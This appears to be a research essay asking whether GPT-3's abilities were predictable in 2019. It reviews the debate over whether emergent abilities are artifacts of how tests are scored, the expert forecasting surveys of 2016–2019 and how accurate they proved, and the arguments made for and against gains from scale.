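Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores stay near chance up to some model size, then rise well above chance. By this definition, a forecaster can't predict an emergent ability by extrapolating from small models' scores, because those scores are flat. They report that three-digit addition emerges at 13 billion parameters, four- and five-digit addition at 175 billion, and above-chance performance on the WiC benchmark at 540 billion. They add that these sizes aren't fixed, since better training data might produce an ability in a smaller model.

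Ganguli and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing gives 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. In a series of Google models that write computer programs, the share of problems solved hardly changed over a hundredfold increase in size, then rose from 6% to 13% when the size doubled. They wrote that it was not clear when or why such jumps happen.

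Flat scores are hard to forecast from because they are compatible with almost any later result. At 1.3 billion parameters, the GPT-3 series scored 0.6% on three-digit addition and 0.2% on reversed words. The largest model could do three-digit addition but still failed at reversed words, and a forecaster could not have predicted that difference from the earlier scores alone.

### The reply that the scoring creates the jumps

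Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the way researchers keep score. An exact-match score gives a model nothing for an answer with four digits right out of five. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and errors in different digits are independent, then its chance of getting all L digits right is:

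whole-answer accuracy = p^L

Suppose each tenfold increase in size adds 20 points to a model's accuracy on single digits. The table shows the resulting accuracy on sums with five-digit answers.

| Relative size | Digits right | Whole answers right | Wrong digits per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.001% | 4.5 |
| 10 | 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 100 | 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
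| 10,000 | 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The second and fourth columns change by the same amount in every row. The third stays near zero and then rises sharply, although the models themselves don't change suddenly. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. On 100 questions, the second model would most likely get none right, and a researcher would record that it can't add.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 and on related models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Each prompt contained two solved examples and asked for a two-digit multiplication or a four-digit addition. Accuracy on whole answers showed the familiar jump as model size increased. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with size. With a larger set of problems, even the smallest model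 got some whole answers right, more often than chance. Accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

They found the same thing in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had reported there appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice. Multiple choice is all-or-nothing too, since a model that gives the right option a probability of 49% may score the same as one that gives it 1%. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer.

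The researchers also created an emergent ability on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted a photograph as rebuilt only if its error was below a fixed limit, larger networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly.

Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the emergent abilities reported so far in large language models might well be an illusion, but that they were not claiming such models cannot have emergent abilities.

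### Does the reply work for GPT-3?

In their GPT-3 experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues had no model between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, because OpenAI's service offered only models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion. Most of the jump in arithmetic in the original tests falls within that gap, so the curve from Schaeffer and colleagues is smooth there partly because they had no data points in that range.

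The full GPT-3 series includes a model in that gap, and inverting the formula gives the digit accuracy implied by each model's whole-answer score. Assuming three-digit answers, the smallest model got 11% of digits right, the 6.7-billion-parameter model 21%, the 13-billion-parameter model 44%, and GPT-3 93%. A fifty-fold increase in size added 10 points, and the next doubling added 23. About half of the sums have four digits, but using four in the formula gives the same pattern. All-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the jump, but digit accuracy still rises much faster above 6.7 billion parameters.

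Converting whole-answer scores into digit accuracies would not have produced a good forecast in 2019. Converting the scores of the four smallest models, extending the results with a logistic curve and converting back gives 16% for two-digit addition and 4% for three-digit addition, slightly worse than extending the whole-answer scores directly. The calculation is rough because errors in neighbouring digits are not independent, and counting correct digits directly might have revealed more progress than the formula implies.

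Tokens complicate the formula further, because GPT-3 reads and writes numbers in chunks that can span several digits. *bpe blues +*, a blog post on how the GPT models split text, counts 95.7% of four-digit numbers as two tokens, 2.0% as one and 2.4% as three. A four-digit answer therefore usually requires two correct tokens, and p² produces a much gentler curve than p⁴.

The post also suggests why small models were so bad at arithmetic. Numbers are not always split into tokens at the same place, so a model can't simply line up hundreds with hundreds. The author thought this made arithmetic look harder for GPT, although the same problem with words had not stopped the models from writing well. The inconsistent splits may also explain why GPT-3 did better at three-digit subtraction than at three-digit addition, since the difference between two three-digit numbers never has more than three digits.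 A forecaster who knew about tokens in 2019 would probably have been more pessimistic about arithmetic, and therefore less accurate.

Tokenization doesn't fully explain GPT-3's trouble with arithmetic. If it were the main obstacle, writing numbers with separators that force a more regular split should help. MIT CSAIL's *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers* reports that few-shot prompting failed completely on numbers delimited by commas. GPT-3 added better in the ordinary format, which was presumably far more common in its training data.

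### Jumps that survive a finer score

Wei and colleagues considered the scoring explanation a year before Schaeffer and colleagues published theirs. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' loss on the right answers improved while their scores stayed near chance, which supports the idea of hidden progress. But a forecaster needs to know the model size at which scores will start to rise, and they could not use the loss to predict it.

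Du and colleagues (2024) tested finer scores in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They took snapshots of models during training and gave them MMLU and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. They scored each snapshot by accuracy, by the probability it gave to the right choice, and by the Brier score. All three scores began to improve only once the model's loss on its training text had dropped below a certain threshold, and they concluded that "continuous metrics cannot eliminate the observed tipping point."

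They proposed defining emergence by loss instead of size: an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This definition is useful to a laboratory that follows others, because once one model has crossed the threshold for an ability, the laboratory can expect a smaller model to cross it too if trained long enough to reach the same loss. The definition would not have helped with GPT-3. Even someone who had predicted GPT-3's loss exactly would not have known that this loss was just below the threshold for three-digit addition, because no earlier model in the series had reached that threshold.

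*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also disputes the BIG-Bench evidence. Schaeffer and colleagues had looked for jumps with a formula that divides the total rise in a score by the median step between models. In the survey's example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, so the formula divides the total rise of 85 by the median of 10 and gives 8.5. That is below the threshold for emergence, although most people would call the last step a jump. The survey also lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and questions about the periodic table, where it finds that changing the metric does not remove the discontinuity.

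Chance may account for some of the jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that small models trained on addition from different random starting points fell into separate clusters, with some runs doing much better than others. The clusters remained under a continuous score, the largest loss on any token of the answer. If large models behave the same way, a single run at each size is a poor guide to the trend. OpenAI published results for only one model at each size, so nobody can tell whether its 13-billion-parameter model was typical or whether another run would have scored, say, 1% or 40% on three-digit addition.

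*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of small models' output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point. The paper interprets this as a real reorganization inside the model. But these measures describe the text that small models write, so they are only weak evidence about arithmetic in GPT-3.

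*Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Schaeffer and colleagues ask whether something inside the model changes suddenly, but anyone who wants to use the model needs the whole answer to be right, including every digit of a sum. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that a metric has to be judged by whether it reflects mastery of the task as well as by its mathematical form.

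### Choosing the test in 2019

Even if a smooth score exists for every ability, researchers must first choose which ability to measure. Radford and colleagues had tested GPT-2 on standard problems in language research. Arithmetic was an unusual test for a model trained to continue web pages. A researcher who tried it would have seen GPT-2 fail about 19 times out of 20 on two-digit sums, and would have needed a reason to go on and count how many digits were correct.

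A fine-tuning experiment would have given the best available reason to predict arithmetic. Fine-tuning, the standard method at the time, can bring out an ability in models far too small to show it from a prompt. Wei and colleagues cite a later study by Nye and colleagues, who fine-tuned models to write out the intermediate steps of a calculation. This helped with eight-digit addition in models with as few as 40 million parameters, a third the size of the smallest GPT-2. A similar result in 2019 would have shown that a transformer can learn to add, and so that a larger one might learn addition from ordinary text.

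Success after fine-tuning would not have shown how much larger a model had to be to do the same task from a prompt. It also would not have distinguished arithmetic from the tasks GPT-3 still failed. The best fine-tuned models already scored 76% on WiC, while GPT-3 stayed at chance. An experimenter who took success after fine-tuning as a sign that prompting would soon work would have been right about addition, but would have underestimated the compute needed for WiC by a factor of eight.

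## What did expert surveys and forecasting platforms say in 2019?

Three surveys, in 2016, 2018 and 2019, asked AI researchers when machines would gain particular abilities or take over human work. None predicted GPT-3, because none had a question that fitted it. The closest questions asked when AI would translate, write essays or write simple computer programs, and in autumn 2019 researchers typically expected this between 2025 and 2028. The 2016 forecasts were too late for language and code and too early for most games and robots. The dates also shift by several years depending on how the organizers worded the questions and combined the answers.

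### Three surveys

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported on a May and June 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 replied. The survey covered 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, and each respondent saw a few of them. AI Impacts, the research project that ran the survey, published a longer account in *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

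Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked instead what share of paid human tasks AI could do. They collected 164 complete responses at three conferences in summer 2018. The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of them, and expected 40% in five years and 60% in ten. But the answers covered the whole range of possibilities, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw little value in them as quantitative forecasts. The survey also asked how likely certain events were in the next three years, such as the arrival of self-driving cars. On these questions, 41 of 157 experts were overconfident, giving at least one answer of 0% or 100%.

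*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the survey closest in time to GPT-3, which ran from 16 September to 13 October 2019. The team contacted all 2,652 researchers who had published at the 2018 meetings of the two conferences that Grace and colleagues had used. Some people received a form with questions missing, so the team sent a corrected one in March 2020. 524 people replied, and 296 gave usable forecasts. Each respondent saw three milestones from a list of more than twenty, which produced an average of 36.5 forecasts per milestone.

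Zhang and colleagues published these forecasts in June 2022, so an outsider in 2019 could not have used them, but they are evidence of what experts believed at the time. The answers from March 2020, however, came after the cut-off for the main test, and OpenAI's scaling laws were already public by then.

### The dates for language

For each milestone, half the respondents named the years by which they thought it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and the others gave its probability by three fixed dates. Zhang and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three numbers, producing a curve of how that person's probability rises over time. Two numbers, called shape and scale, define each curve. The group's forecast was the curve with the median shape and median scale across respondents. Grace and colleagues had instead averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, which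 is more sensitive to extreme answers.

The table gives the year in which the group's probability reaches 50%, and the last column gives the years in which it reaches 25% and 75%. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 results with their own method, so the table shows two dates for that survey.

| Milestone | 2016 survey, as first published | 2016 survey, recalculated | 2019 survey | 2019 survey, 25% to 75% |
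|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2024 | 2026 | 2024–2028 |
| Write a history essay that earns high grades | 2026 | 2025 | 2027 | 2024–2030 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2024 | 2031 | 2028 | 2025–2033 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | 2059 | 2034 | 2029–2042 |
| Answer short factual questions, using the internet | 2023 | | not asked | |
| Answer open-ended factual questions, using the internet | 2026 | | not asked | |

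The forecast date for a bestseller moved by 25 years, far more than the others in the table. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may reflect progress with transformers, such as Google's BERT. The shift is uncertain, since only 27 people answered this question in 2016 and 35 in 2019. In one of the statistical tests, chance would produce a gap this large about 5.5% of the time. The older averaging method gives a shift of 15 years instead of 25. Respondents also disagreed widely. When the 2019 survey asked some of them how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, their answers ranged from 3 to 1,000.

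The forecast date for human-level machine intelligence barely changed, from 2058 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2019 survey. Respondents may still have become less confident, because the 2019 definition was easier to meet. It required machines to outperform the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, while the 2016 definition required them to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Zhang and colleagues also put the original question to people who had answered it in 2016. Among the 49 whose answers they could match, the combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, though a group that small could shift this much by chance. There is no sign that GPT-2, released seven months before the 2019 survey, led respondents to expect human-level machine intelligence sooner.

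In 2019, half the respondents estimated the chance of reaching each milestone within one year, which is the best test of near-term expectations. For nearly all of them, that year included GPT-3's release. The median answer was 5% for translation, 5% for the essay, 8% for Python and 0% for the bestseller. These low probabilities were reasonable. By January 2022, a year and a half after GPT-3's release, Zhang and colleagues counted two milestones from the 2016 survey as achieved, one in poker and one in Atari video games, and credited neither to GPT-3. They thought that recent language models might already be able to write the essay, but knew of nobody who had tested this. A researcher could therefore have answered every language question in the survey sensibly without foreseeing GPT-3.

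### How the wording moved the dates

People give different forecasts when asked for a year than when asked for a probability. In 2016, the median respondent asked for a year put even odds on high-level machine intelligence within 40 years. When AI Impacts asked others how likely it was within 40 years, the median answer was 30%. Likewise, the half of the sample asked for a year put even odds on the history essay within 7 years, while the half asked for a probability gave it only a 25% chance within 10.

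In 2019 the effect on the essay task was reversed. Respondents who named a year put even odds 10 years away, while those who gave probabilities put 50% on 5 years and 85% on 10. This is likely because the organizers had changed the dates on the form, from 10, 20 and 50 years in 2016 to 1, 5 and 10 in 2019. If people spread their probabilities across whatever dates they see, they will give 10 years a higher probability when it is the latest date than when it is the earliest. The median probability of reaching a milestone within 10 years rose between the two surveys for all four of the writing, translation and coding tasks, probably in part because of the new dates.

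The version that asks for a year did not change, so it gives a cleaner comparison. In that version, only the bestseller clearly came closer, with the median time until a 50% chance falling from 30 years to 15. The median fell from 7 years to 5 for translation, stayed at 10 for Python, and rose from 7 to 10 for the essay. The essay task had also become harder, changing from a high school paper to a ten-page paper for a college class.

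The two surveys also defined reaching a milestone differently. In 2016 a task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. In 2019 respondents predicted when somebody would achieve the milestone and make it public. A model like GPT-3 was arguably feasible by mid-2019, although nobody published one until May 2020. Because the 2019 definition was stricter, respondents who gave an earlier date that year, as they did for 13 of 18 milestones, must have become more optimistic or at least answered as if they had. When the 2019 date is later, as with translation, they may only have been allowing time for a laboratory to take an interest.

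The method of combining answers matters about as much as the wording. The same 2016 answers about Python give a forecast of 2024 if one averages the probabilities, 2026 if one takes the median reply of those who named a year, and 2031 with the method that Zhang and colleagues used. Researchers became more optimistic about Python between 2016 and 2019 according to Zhang and colleagues' method, but more pessimistic if one averages the probabilities.

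### How the 2016 forecasts turned out

Levermore (2023) checked all 32 milestones from the 2016 survey, using the answers of respondents who named years. The survey defined a task as feasible if a laboratory could do it within a year, so Levermore compared the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey with what AI systems had publicly done by February 2023, six and a half years after it. By this count, the experts expected AI to reach about 9 milestones, and it reached 10.

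Levermore also calculated the experts' Brier score, here the average squared gap between each probability and the outcome (1 or 0). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. Multiplying all their waiting times by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. Levermore concluded that the experts had been fairly accurate.

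However, a score of 0.21 is unimpressive. Someone who had given every milestone a 31% chance, matching the ten of 32 that were met, would also have scored 0.21. That person would have needed to know the total in advance, which the experts did not, but the comparison suggests that the experts were better at judging the overall pace than at telling which milestones would come first. The method partly explains the weak score, since Levermore rounded most forecasts down to 10%, 50% or 90%.

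The errors have a pattern. The experts gave eight milestones at least even odds by the date of the check, and four of these had not happened: folding laundry, beating the best players at StarCraft and at Angry Birds, and learning Atari games from 20 minutes of play. Six milestones happened despite worse than even odds, and five of the six involve language or code:

- writing simple Python programs
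- answering open-ended factual questions
- answering questions that have no definite answer
- explaining a computer's moves in a game
- transcribing speech

Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* describes the same pattern, with faster progress than forecast in language and programming and slower progress in games and robotics. It dates the Python milestone to 2021, about five years earlier than the experts expected.

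By some accounts, at least one game milestone came early: beating professional game testers at every Atari game. Zhang and colleagues count it as achieved in March 2020 by DeepMind's program Agent57, more than thirteen years before the recalculated date from the 2016 survey. *atari early* also concludes that the task was probably feasible well before 2026, the year by which the median respondent had given it a 50% chance. Levermore counts neither this milestone nor the high-school essay as achieved, whereas Planned Obsolescence credits ChatGPT and GPT-4 with the essay. Because there are so few milestones, counting both as achieved by February 2023 would raise the experts' score from 0.21 to 0.26, which is slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

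A forecaster in 2019 could not have known any of this, because hardly any of the milestones had resolved. Knowing that experts underestimated progress in language would have been a reason to expect more from the next model, but not to expect it in 2020.

### What they said about computing power

Two of the surveys asked about compute directly. One was AI Impacts' 2016 survey, which asked respondents to imagine that the price of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 over the previous decade instead of the actual factor of 20. The median answer was that AI would have made 50% less progress. Respondents gave the same answer for half as much progress in algorithms, and estimated smaller losses from halving the number of researchers, the funding or the work on datasets. Researchers thus already regarded hardware as one of the main causes of progress.

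Gruetzemacher and colleagues showed people OpenAI's chart of training compute and asked whether the trend, a doubling every three and a half months, would continue. The combined forecast gave it a better than 75% chance of lasting ten more years, which would have multiplied the compute of the largest training run by about 20 billion. At the estimated price of GPT-3's training, such a run would cost hundreds of times the world's annual economic output, and still several times that output if computing became a hundred times cheaper. Respondents presumably read the question as asking whether compute would keep growing fast. Anyone who took their answer literally would have overestimated GPT-3's training compute by a factor of almost 300.

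Respondents to the same survey estimated how much faster AI would progress if every researcher had unlimited compute. Just over half said it would at least double the pace, and the rest expected a smaller effect.

### What the questions left out

None of the milestones in the 2016 or 2019 survey concerned a general text model that picks up tasks from its prompt. The similar-sounding "one-shot learning" milestone was about images. The system sees a single labelled image of an object, such as a platypus, and must then recognize platypuses in nature photographs. The milestones on answering factual questions let the system search the internet, while GPT-3 had to answer from its parameters. No milestone referred to a model's size, its loss or its score on a named language benchmark, so the surveys covered none of the quantities that a forecaster could have extrapolated.

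Each milestone also described a single task and required performance at human or expert level. This format suits a field in which researchers build a separate system for each task and improve it until it beats people. GPT-3 could attempt translation, trivia, arithmetic and word puzzles with a single set of parameters, but it was worse than a competent person at much of this, so it would score close to zero on a list of such milestones.

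Gruetzemacher and colleagues came closest to asking the right question. They distinguished collections of narrow systems from a "broadly capable" system, a single algorithm that can do a wide variety of tasks. They asked when such collections would manage 50%, 90% and 99% of human tasks. For a broad system they asked only about 90% and 99%, because they did not think one that could do just half of human tasks was feasible. The median respondent expected the 90% level in 32.5 years. By leaving out the 50% level for broad systems, they did not ask about general but mediocre models like GPT-3.

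Forecasting platforms and contests can ask narrower questions than these surveys, with a named test and a closing date. The language-benchmark questions that Planned Obsolescence reviews began in mid-2021, a year after GPT-3, so they concern later models. A similar question in 2019 would have reflected GPT-3's progress only if it had measured the right quantity, such as the best score without fine-tuning or the largest number of parameters. GPT-3 would not have changed the answer to a question about the top SuperGLUE score, because it fell well short of the record.

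Collections of past scores contain no forecasts, so they avoid the problem of wording. Zhang and colleagues mention one that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, started in 2017. To make a forecast from it, users have to choose a series of scores and extend it themselves, which raises the same difficulties as extending GPT-2's scores.

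## Who expected large gains from scale, who did not, and why?

In 2019 several people argued in print that much larger language models would be much more capable, and GPT-3 showed that they were right. None of them published a numerical prediction of what such a model could do, and most sceptics gave no numbers either. The record therefore shows who correctly expected improvement from scale, but not who could have forecast GPT-3's abilities.

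### The case for scale before GPT-3

The GPT-2 paper made the most specific argument, that a model has to learn tasks such as translation to predict the web pages that contain them. Researchers who train a program to translate score it only on the translation, while they score a language model on every word of the page, including the translation. The paper concluded that a model that predicted the whole page as well as possible would also translate as well as possible.

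This reasoning applies to a perfect predictor and does not show how close a real model will come. In early experiments, Radford and colleagues found that large enough models did learn tasks this way, but much more slowly than with direct training. They had some evidence that a model larger than GPT-2 would do better, since GPT-2's error on its training text was about as high as on new text, and both errors were still falling as models grew. But they did not know whether extra data and size would make up for reading text only from left to right, a weakness that Google's BERT had exposed.

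A month after GPT-2's announcement, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) made a much broader argument, based on 70 years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had tried to build in human knowledge, but general methods that could use more computation later outperformed those systems. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, expected this to continue because computation keeps getting cheaper.

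Sutton's essay contains no dates, model sizes or predictions about language models, and its four examples are all fields in which general methods had already proved more effective. Cheaper computation also explains very little of the increase in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If the price of computation halves every two years, it would have fallen by about a third in the fifteen months between the two models, while the compute used for training rose roughly a hundredfold. Most of that increase came from OpenAI's decision to spend more, and no one could have predicted from Sutton's history when a laboratory would do that.

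Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019) replied in *A Better Lesson* that the successes Sutton credited to computation also depended on human design. Image classifiers, for example, work well partly because people built in the assumption that an object stays the same when it moves across the picture. Brooks also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper at the old rate. Neither objection ruled out GPT-3, which used a human-designed network and a larger budget.

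Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist with a widely read blog, argued in February 2019 that GPT-2 was a step toward general intelligence because much of intelligence consists of prediction. But he also wrote that the best AI of 2019 was about as good as a brain running at 5% capacity, as quoted in (Roughly) Daily's *By far, the greatest danger of Artificial Intelligence is that people conclude*.

Gwern Branwen's *2019 News*, a review of the year, comes closest to describing what GPT-3 did. Branwen wrote that scaling continued to work far past the point where critics had said it would fail. He expected that very large networks of simple units would eventually learn tasks from few or no examples, without special modules for reasoning. He did not say how large the networks would need to be or when this would happen, and he had in mind systems trained on many kinds of tasks and data, whereas GPT-3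 learned from text alone. The review mentions the imprisonment of the Chinese gene-editing scientist He Jiankui, which became public on 30 December 2019, so the review dates from almost exactly the cut-off for the main test.

### What people at OpenAI expected

Before GPT-3, OpenAI's staff said little in public beyond expressing general confidence. In summer 2019 Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, said that neural networks would "do amazing things" with enough compute and data. Dario Amodei, who led research there, had co-authored both the GPT-2 paper and OpenAI's analysis of training compute. Neither published a forecast of what a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2 could do.

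*The Scaling Hypothesis* also quotes recollections that make the staff sound less certain. Greg Brockman said the team building OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 kept waiting to reach a limit and never did. Wojciech Zaremba recalled that some colleagues had thought reinforcement learning, the method behind that program, might be a dead end, and were surprised when existing methods worked extremely well at a larger scale. Sutskever said in retrospect that the ideas behind deep learning as a whole had been there all along, but people had lacked data, compute and the conviction that combining them would work.

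Branwen thinks OpenAI built GPT-3 before richer laboratories did because it believed in scaling. In his account, DeepMind believed that it had to discover the right algorithms piece by piece before scaling them up, and Google Brain preferred projects with practical uses. OpenAI could not outspend either, so it bet on scaling, which they doubted. Five months after GPT-3 appeared, nobody else had published a model with more than 17 billion parameters that used all of them on every token. This supports his view that few organizations shared OpenAI's belief.

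OpenAI's decision to train GPT-3 is weaker evidence of what it expected than a forecast would be, because the decision is compatible with both near certainty and serious doubt. If success would be worth a hundred times the cost of a training run, the run is worth paying for even at a 5% chance of success.

### How much ability does a lower loss buy?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), a heavy user of GPT-2, called the GPT-3 paper disappointing within days of its release. A later essay by the same blogger, *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), breaks the enthusiasts' argument into four steps:

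1. Loss will keep falling as laboratories add compute and data.
2. It may fall all the way to the floor set by the real unpredictability of text.
3. A model at that floor would have a large share of all human abilities, because predicting a textbook or a debate between economists requires being able to write one.
4. Each affordable increase in scale makes models noticeably more capable.

nostalgebraist accepted the first three steps and disputed the fourth. A forecaster needs the fourth step most, because the others are compatible with a hundredfold increase in compute that changes almost nothing a user would notice. The valuable abilities might all lie in the last sliver of loss above the floor.

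In 2019 the main evidence for the fourth step was the improvement across GPT-2's four sizes. Branwen writes that the argument from perfect prediction had never convinced him, although he could find no fault in its logic. GPT-3 changed his mind by showing that a realistic increase in scale was enough.

His estimate of how much the loss fell is wrong, however. He writes that GPT-3 roughly halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second in nats. GPT-2's perplexity on its web text was about 10, a loss of 2.3 nats, so the true fall was about a quarter. nostalgebraist's essay repeats the 50% figure. The correction strengthens the enthusiasts' case, because it means GPT-3's new abilities came with a smaller improvement in prediction. But the mistake also shows how loosely people were connecting loss to ability, even after GPT-3's results were known.

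### The case against

Two of the best-known critiques of GPT-2 date from 2020, too late for the main test but written before their authors could have used GPT-3. In January the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of the idea that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience, with little built in. GPT-2 was trained on an enormous amount of text and wrote fluently, but it got questions wrong that a child could answer. When a prompt described six frogs on a log, then had two leave and three join, it gave the total as 17. Marcus concluded that researchers should invest in other approaches. He had long wanted networks designed with more built-in knowledge about language and the world.

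When Alexander tried Marcus's examples on a version of GPT-3 in 2022, it got most of them right. GPT-2's mistakes therefore did not show a fixed limit of the approach, though a reader of Marcus's essay might have thought they did. The correct answers do not disprove Marcus's broader claim that such models lack a dependable understanding of the world. By August 2020, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had published new questions that GPT-3 failed. The two sides had never agreed on a set of questions and a passing score, so each new list could restart the argument.

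In a paper that won an award in 2020, the linguist Emily Bender and her colleague Alexander Koller made an argument that depends less on examples. They defined meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker wants to achieve. Because text contains only the words, they argued, a system trained only on text can't learn meaning. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their messages. The octopus can manage small talk, but it can't give useful advice when one of them asks how to fend off a bear with some sticks. In an appendix, they gave GPT-2 the bear question and some simple sums, and it did badly on both.

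GPT-3's arithmetic scores are relevant to the second half of that test. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 no worked examples, so the fair comparison is GPT-3's zero-shot score, which was 77% on two-digit addition. The comparison is still loose, because their sums were written in words and the GPT-3 paper's in digits. Advice about the bear is harder to score. In the closest test in the GPT-3 paper, the model had to choose which of two ways to do an everyday physical task would work. GPT-3 got 83% right, but nostalgebraist pointed out that scores on this test had almost levelled off as models grew.

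The argument from the definition of meaning has no implications for test scores, so no score could refute it. Someone could accept it completely and still expect GPT-3 to pass every exam by imitating people who understood the subject. The octopus story adds a testable claim, that imitation will fail on unfamiliar problems. GPT-3's success on sums that were almost entirely missing from its training text is evidence against a strong version of that claim.

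In 2019, some critics would also have had more to say about scale than others. Brooks questioned the cost of scale, and Marcus questioned how much it could achieve. Bender and Koller objected to training on text alone, however large the model. Bisk and colleagues expected diminishing returns from larger models, which was the easiest of these claims to check against GPT-3.

### From disappointment to hype

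nostalgebraist's main complaint about GPT-3 was that it was "just a bigger GPT-2". GPT-2 had taught people something new about the power of large transformers, and by May 2020 everyone knew it. The evidence for learning from the prompt also looked weak. On SuperGLUE, one worked example helped, but adding more made little difference. In arithmetic, the prompts contained 50 solved sums, and nostalgebraist asked what the fiftieth could teach a model that the first 49 had not. On many tasks GPT-3 only matched a fine-tuned BERT-Large, which was about 500 times smaller.

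GPT-3 did impress the blogger nostalgebraist with one result, its correct use of invented words in all six cases that OpenAI tried. Earlier language models had struggled with this task, and nostalgebraist was surprised that the researchers had not tested more cases.

A commenter asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted for a model of 175 billion parameters. Nostalgebraist answered that language modelling would improve, gains on other tasks would continue, and fine-tuned models would keep a large advantage. This describes the results well, but nostalgebraist wrote it after reading them, and the commenter suspected hindsight. The prediction still left out arithmetic.

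In the first week after the GPT-3 paper's release, nostalgebraist found it disappointing because its results were what one would expect. This reaction combined dismissal with a claim of foresight, whereas Branwen writes in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that researchers dismissed GPT-3 first and claimed foresight later.

Opinion changed after OpenAI let outsiders use GPT-3 in the summer of 2020. By 20 July the *Independent* was calling it "mind-blowing". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the hype was "way too much" and that the model had serious weaknesses and sometimes made "very silly mistakes" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2020).

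Users had found real uses that the benchmarks did not cover. But playing with a model is a biased way to measure it. People reword a prompt until it works and then share the best result, so readers see what a person and a model achieved together. The scores in the GPT-3 paper, by contrast, probably understate what the model could do. nostalgebraist thought that OpenAI had often used the first reasonable prompt it came up with, and that better wording could have raised some scores considerably. Opinion therefore changed in 2020 both because people measured GPT-3 differently and because they discovered new abilities.

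### Was GPT-3 on trend?

In November 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers who worry about the dangers of advanced AI, debated whether AI progress is gradual. Yudkowsky expected abrupt leaps. Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI while it was developing GPT-3, expected most measures of progress to follow their past trends. GPT-3 became a test case in the discussion that followed.

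One commenter posted a graph of perplexity on the Penn Treebank, which showed GPT-3 ahead of the trend, but only by a year or two of ordinary progress. Branwen replied that nobody cares about perplexity for its own sake, and that no one could have used the graph to predict the perplexity at which a model would start to learn from examples, write useful programs or be able to break into computers. He asked for a link to anyone who had predicted in 2018 what GPT-2 and GPT-3 would do at their actual sizes. The commenter had none, and answered that this was a much more specific question than whether the scores were on trend.

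GPT-3's loss was within 0.03 nats of what the January 2020 scaling law predicted for its compute. It reached that loss earlier than the trend over time implied, because OpenAI used almost ten times as much compute as Google had used for T5 seven months before. Even if loss falls smoothly with compute, it will drop suddenly over time whenever somebody sharply increases spending. People who hold the gradual view therefore need to forecast spending as well as loss.

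Performance on individual tasks was much less regular. Christiano's supporters cited a Google chatbot whose ratings by human judges improved almost in a straight line as its perplexity fell, and they expected most abilities, with the possible exception of arithmetic, to behave the same way. GPT-3's results fit this only in part. Its average score across many benchmarks rose steadily with size, but its accuracy on three-digit addition rose sharply and its accuracy at comparing word meanings stayed at chance. Another participant explained that a gradual curve could still surprise people, because a laboratory that makes its next model ten times larger may skip the whole range of sizes over which an ability slowly appears.

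The trend in economic value was the hardest to judge. One participant noted that language models of this kind had earned almost nothing until GPT-3 and then started to bring in money, which looks like a jump. The reply was that every new product goes from no sales to some sales, so the first sale is weak evidence about whether progress is gradual. Neither side had a curve linking loss to revenue. In a later note to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen describes ChatGPT as a somewhat improved model with a more convenient interface, and says that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen how popular it would become. Demand can evidently rise sharply without a comparable improvement in the model.

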